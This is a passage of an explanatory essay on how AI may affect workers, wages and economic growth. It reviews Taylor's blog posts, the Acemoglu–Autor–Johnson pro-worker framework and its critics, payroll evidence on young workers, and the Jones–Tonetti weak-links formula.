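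Despite these objections, Taylor concedes that existing arrangements already influence which technologies people develop. Rich countries' money shapes medical research, and a treatment that opens a new market among insured patients may attract more investment than one that cuts an existing cost by 10 percent. Executives may prefer technologies that replace workers, venture capitalists may prefer companies that need few employees, and governments tend to fund research with safe but modest results. He sees "a lot of useful thinking to be done" about these incentives.

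This is close to Acemoglu's premise that technology has no fixed direction. It also weakens the case against government intervention, because insurance rules, research grants and taxes already influence which technologies get developed. But bad incentives now don't prove that Congress would choose better ones, so Taylor can accept Acemoglu's premise and still doubt that government should try to steer technology.

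### What would make AI pro-worker?

In 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson tried to say more exactly what the goal should be. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities", and sort technologies into five categories, four of which they illustrate with electrical work:

| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
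|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fiber optics | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-leveling | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |

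The electric cable stripper lets electricians work faster, but it may not help them, because the price of their work may fall by more than their output rises. The oximeter lets a medical technician take a reading that once required a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. This helps the technician but may reduce the value of other people's skills.

Tools often fit several categories. The three economists imagine an assistant for aircraft mechanics that creates new work by helping them diagnose rare faults, but also lets novices compete with veterans. They contrast two real apps that manage low-wage workers, one designed to support custodians and one that Amazon uses to direct delivery drivers. They suspect that the apps use much the same technology and differ in what the employer intends. If so, a government that subsidized the first kind of app might end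 up paying for the second.

The economists also explain why the market might produce too few pro-worker tools. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because a firm depends on their knowledge, and managers can gain by automating those jobs even when total productivity falls. AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and many researchers consider it the highest goal to build machines that outperform people at everything. The economists admit that there are no authoritative estimates of how AI investment is split between automation and pro-worker tools, and they rely on anecdotal evidence that automation gets most of the attention.

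Their nine policy proposals start with health care and education, where the government is already a major buyer. Public insurance pays for 43 percent of US health spending, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending. They also want AI experts in government, research grants for tools that work well with people, prize competitions, more equal taxes on labor and capital, stronger antitrust enforcement, a voice for workers, legal protection against firms that train AI on workers' expertise, and looser occupational licensing.

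The economist Joshua Gans found the central category incoherent. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability tends to make it less valuable. Gans compares this with education, where universal literacy reduced the premium for reading, yet nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. He also sees no clear market failure comparable to the unpriced cost of pollution, and calls the proposals a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to any such failure.

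Both halves of the definition can hold at once if demand for a skill grows faster than the number of people who have it, as happens when new tasks appear. But Gans is right that this describes few tools, and the education example shows that "not unambiguously pro-worker" includes things most people would want. The licensing proposal has the same problem, since it would help nurses do work now reserved for doctors, which the economists themselves class as ambiguous. Gans is less fair about market failure, because automating a job to capture a worker's high pay is a recognizable market failure when it reduces total output. His complaint about the policies is stronger, because most of the nine would do little to stop such automation.

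Gans also thinks the direction of technology is a choice, and noted in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that he and Andrew Leigh had argued this. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) takes his critique further, arguing that effects on jobs are too unpredictable for Washington to plan, which is close to Taylor's first objection. In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the effect on labor depends on the economy, not the technology, because people may buy so much more of a cheaper product that making it takes more workers. This is a fair warning about predicting employment from a tool's design. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson partly allow for it, since they call labor-augmenting and capital-augmenting technologies ambiguous because of falling prices.

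### Taylor's post of March 2026

Taylor's Conversable Economist post on the 2026 paper is more favorable than his 2023 post. He quotes the paper's definition, mentions several of its examples, and says one piece of evidence stuck with him. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and within a decade adoption rose from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all of them. A federal subsidy likewise helped connect schools to the internet, and by 2021, 95 percent of public school classrooms had WiFi. These cases are good evidence that government can spread a technology. However, neither the paper nor Taylor says whether the records made doctors' and nurses' expertise more valuable, which the pro-worker test requires.

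Taylor also says that the tax code favors investment in machinery over training, and that the two "could be at least equalized". ITIF points out that firms can already deduct training immediately, which makes it an awkward example. The larger gap is between taxes on machinery and taxes on workers' earnings. Taylor ends by saying that the future uses of AI depend on the incentives and beliefs of managers and of the firms that develop and use it, and on workers' willingness to learn new skills.

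He does not mention his three earlier objections, but this is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because he does not withdraw them either and most of the post summarizes other people's work. He had already emphasized incentives in 2023, in the concessions that followed his objections. Equalizing tax treatment also requires much less foresight from economists than redirecting AI research would, so he could support it without giving up his first doubt. He leaves government out of his closing list of those whose incentives and beliefs matter. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), published that August, does not settle whether he changed his mind. It discusses how quickly AI might raise output, and mentions politics only as something that could slow the process.

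## What the three effects say about AI

Taylor's March 2026 post on AI is mostly about displacement, and his August 2026 post is about productivity. He mentions new tasks only in passing.

### Jobs that vanish and jobs that change

In March, Taylor wrote on Conversable Economist that a key issue is whether AI will eliminate jobs, as happened with switchboard operators, or change them, as the internet changed his own. He finds it obvious that many jobs will change.

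The tractor, another of his examples, fits neither case. It greatly reduced the number of American farmers, but farming is still a job. So workers who learn that AI will change their job still don't know how many people will hold it afterwards. In the framework, that number depends on whether demand for the product grows enough to make up for the labor saved on each unit.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses radiologists to show that partial automation can raise pay. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medicine should stop training radiologists, yet there are more of them today and they earn more. Radiologists also do work other than reading scans, and that work can become more valuable when a machine reads the scans. Jones thinks automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise wages, but automating all of them lowers wages, as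 he expects for Uber drivers.

Taylor also quotes Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's argument that AI will usually be better at helping experts than at replacing them. In their account, older software follows fixed rules, which suits it to routine tasks. AI learns from examples and can improvise, so it can help with work that requires judgment, but it is less trustworthy on its own. A tool has to be nearly flawless to replace a person, since nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invents values or a robotic surgeon that fails during a bypass. One that is far from perfect, such as a stethoscope, can still help because the user supplies the expertise.

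The three economists qualify this more than Taylor's excerpt suggests. They think AI will probably automate many core roles in customer service, translation, coding and medical diagnosis. They also say the core work of teachers, health workers and craft workers is unsuited to full automation, but they add "at least at present".

The Remote Labor Index is a partial test. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects.

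A success rate of 2.5 percent is far from flawless, which fits the economists' premise, but firms can save money by automating before AI is flawless. Suppose a freelancer charges $500, and a firm tries AI first and hires the freelancer only if the result is bad. At a 2.5 percent success rate, this saves money only if running the AI and checking its work cost less than $12.50. At 40 percent, the limit would be $200. The firm would still need someone who can recognize bad work, but it would buy much less of the freelancer's time. Near-flawless performance matters where mistakes are dangerous or hard to spot, as in surgery, and much less where a client can look at a draft and reject it.

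The other half of the argument, that imperfect tools make experts better, has mixed support. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a study of call-center workers given an AI assistant. Productivity rose 15 percent overall and 30 percent among novices and less-skilled workers, but highly skilled workers did not improve and the quality of their answers fell slightly. In another study, less-skilled Kenyan entrepreneurs earned lower revenues and profits with an AI assistant than without one, because they followed generic advice that was wrong for their businesses. So an imperfect tool can be valuable, but sometimes only to people who can tell when it is wrong, and the largest gains may go to novices instead of experts.

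### Employment so far

The most detailed evidence of displacement concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarized the latest revision of their study "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Using records from the payroll company ADP, they found no economy-wide job loss associated with AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

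The 19 percent is a decline relative to less exposed occupations, not an absolute fall in employment. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is a gap of 19 percent. Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

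The pattern fits Taylor's distinction between tools that replace workers and tools that help them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. Firms seem to be adjusting by hiring fewer young people, with little change so far in base pay. Employment of young workers declined in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew in those that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Taylor's own example is limited here because he had been editing the journal for years when the internet changed his job, whereas the young workers in the payroll data are having trouble getting a first job.

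It is uncertain how much of this gap AI caused. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations or control for exposure to interest rates and remote work, and it has kept widening since interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. SIEPR adds that two studies found hiring in exposed occupations weakening after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. With extra controls, the decline among young workers becomes notable only in 2024, when AI is a more plausible cause.

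SIEPR finds little sign of displacement in the workforce as a whole. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. These figures are compatible with the payroll data. Unemployment statistics classify people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets hired as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. Young workers are also a small part of each group.

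The brief also cites a study in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years. But some of that growth may have come at the expense of rival firms, as in the French robot studies, so it is weaker evidence of a rise in overall employment than it appears.

### Weak links and economic growth

In August 2026, Taylor argued that AI's effect on economic growth would probably be modest "for a decade or two, anyway". He based this on an article by Jones in the journal Taylor edits. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that rate. Desktop computers now have roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but no one's productivity has risen by that much.

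Jones attributes this to weak links in production. Michael Kremer formalized the idea in 1993, partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because a rubber seal failed in the cold. If every task is necessary, doing some extremely well still leaves output limited by the others. Taylor adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organizations and politics may be slow to change.

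Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for how much output grows when machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

- s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for today.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Below 1, no task is dispensable. At 1 or above, perfecting a single task would make output infinite.

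The formula gives these increases in GDP:

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | One-third of GDP | One-half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

Taylor uses the software example to show that free software would not bring infinite growth. In his talk, Jones said free software would make the country 2 percent richer, which is the result when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.3, the main value in Jones's paper with Tonetti, the gain is less than half as large.

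Taylor also reports that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which he describes as 50 percent of economic inputs. Jones and Tonetti treat cognitive labor as half of all labor, or one-third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, they put the gain at 18 percent, though their formula gives just under 19. The formula also gives 19 percent if cognitive labor is half of GDP and σ is 0.2. Taylor does not mention the elasticity, but the result depends heavily on it. With cognitive labor still at half of GDP, raising σ to 0.5 would mean that GDP doubles.

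There is reasonable evidence that σ is low. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labor at about 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that σ should be lower than these estimates, which also reflect firms moving tasks between people and machines. They also note that computers' share of income in the private business sector fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if cheap computing could not replace other inputs very well.

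Assuming infinite productivity obviously overstates AI's effect. But the formula also understates it by holding everything else constant, so people who used to do cognitive work contribute nothing afterwards, and no further tasks become automated. The second restriction is especially important. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) in the private business sector would have grown 87 percent less. By that estimate, most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks, which the software example rules out. The 87 percent figure is uncertain because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks were automated in each decade.

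When they let automation spread, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives the growth rate in this fast scenario as 13 percent by 2040 but predicts at least 30 percent, expecting automation to come sooner.

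Taylor's "decade or two" fits the slow scenario but not the fast one, and he is more confident than Jones, his source. Jones calls faster growth "distinctly possible" in his abstract, which Taylor (2026) had reprinted a few days earlier in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. In *AI Links, 8/21/2026*, Kling (2026) quotes Jones's warning that his perspective is "inherently speculative" and will probably prove wrong in many ways. Jones also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The weak-links argument makes a sudden jump in growth less likely, but it does not show that growth will stay modest for 20 years.

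Taylor also says growth may be the wrong thing to look at. If AI helps researchers treat cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, the extra years of healthy life could matter more to people than the increase in GDP.

### When modest growth is bad for workers

Acemoglu's forecast is far lower than Jones's 19 percent, although both use task models. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each, and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He then lowered this to less than 0.53 percent, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while later gains would have to come from tasks with no clear measure of success.

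Such a forecast depends on its inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points *a year*, about ten times as much. Acemoglu also relied on estimates of AI's abilities available by 2025. AI has improved since, so his figure for the affected tasks may be too low.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, slow growth is good news only if AI also displaces few workers. If AI displaces many workers and adds little to output, it is a so-so technology, and total wages fall. Taylor does not draw this inference. His August post is about total output, and his March post, which is about jobs, does not discuss growth.

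The 19 percent example shows how this could happen. GDP starts at 100, divided equally between capital, cognitive workers and other workers, with σ at 0.3. After AI takes over all cognitive work at no cost, GDP is 119, and capital and the other workers receive 59.5 each. Total wages fall from 66.7 to 59.5. The remaining workers earn 78 percent more, because their tasks are now the weak links, but the cognitive workers earn nothing. GDP would have had to rise by a third to keep total wages unchanged.

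Displaced workers would not realistically stay idle, but finding other work for them can raise output without restoring their pay. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, GDP would rise to about 148. Total wages would fall to about 25, because twice as many people would be competing for that work with no additional capital. More investment would reduce the fall in wages over time, as would firms using people again for tasks that machines now do.

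Under Acemoglu's forecast, much less displacement would cancel the whole gain for workers. If output rose by only 0.66 percent, a fall in the labor share from 60 to 59.6 percent would be enough. He expects AI to widen the gap between capital and labor income, but to increase inequality among workers less than earlier automation did.

Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, doubts that labor's share of income must fall to zero. The falling share of income paid to computers suggests to him that AI could become so cheap that it earns little, while people earn more for whatever remains scarce. This agrees with one part of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which workers benefit when machines get better at tasks they already do. Wages are at risk while machines are still taking over tasks, and in the long run workers benefit from cheap AI only if they still have tasks to do.

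### New work

Jones and Tonetti's model cannot show whether AI will create such tasks, because its set of tasks is fixed. They treat innovations as new ways to do old tasks, so a GPS-guided tractor is another way to till soil. In March, Taylor said AI might create "new and previously unimagined jobs", but he did not estimate how many.

The best evidence on new work comes from Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller. They used census records from 1940 and 1950 and survey responses from 2011 to 2023 in which people described their occupations in their own words. According to the Stone Center, 18 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. The wage premium for new work linked to technology was four times as large as the premium for new work, such as conference planning, that came from changes in tastes, incomes or demographics.

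This shows that new work can become a large part of the economy, but 18 percent is the total after about half a century, or less than half a percentage point a year. The figure also does not subtract the jobs that disappeared. Labor's share of income fell during part of the same period, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1987–2017, displacement outweighed reinstatement, so even this much new work was not enough to keep the task content of production from shifting against labor.

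The data contain almost no evidence about AI because they end in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Job titles are also an imperfect measure of tasks, since an old job can gain new tasks while keeping its name, as Taylor's did, and a new title may describe much the same work. An occupation can also grow without gaining new tasks. SIEPR reports that postings for software developers have recently grown faster than postings for other occupations, which could mean that cheaper software has increased demand for programmers without creating any new kind of work.

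The historical rate also might not continue. A new task helps labor only while people are better at it than machines, relative to what each costs. Engineers usually had to redesign past machines before using them for a new task, which gave workers time to benefit. AI that learns from examples may take over new tasks sooner. The new-work data cannot show how quickly this will happen, because they measure how many people do new work and what they earn, not how long it takes to automate that work.

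Another concern is that firms in AI-exposed occupations are hiring fewer young people, and people under 30 have been the most likely to hold new kinds of jobs. Young people may be moving into new work elsewhere, or they may be missing the first jobs in which they would have learned to do it. The payroll data show the gap in exposed occupations but don't show which of these is happening.

Acemoglu also expects some of the new tasks that AI creates to be socially harmful, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. This work would still count as reinstatement and could raise wages.
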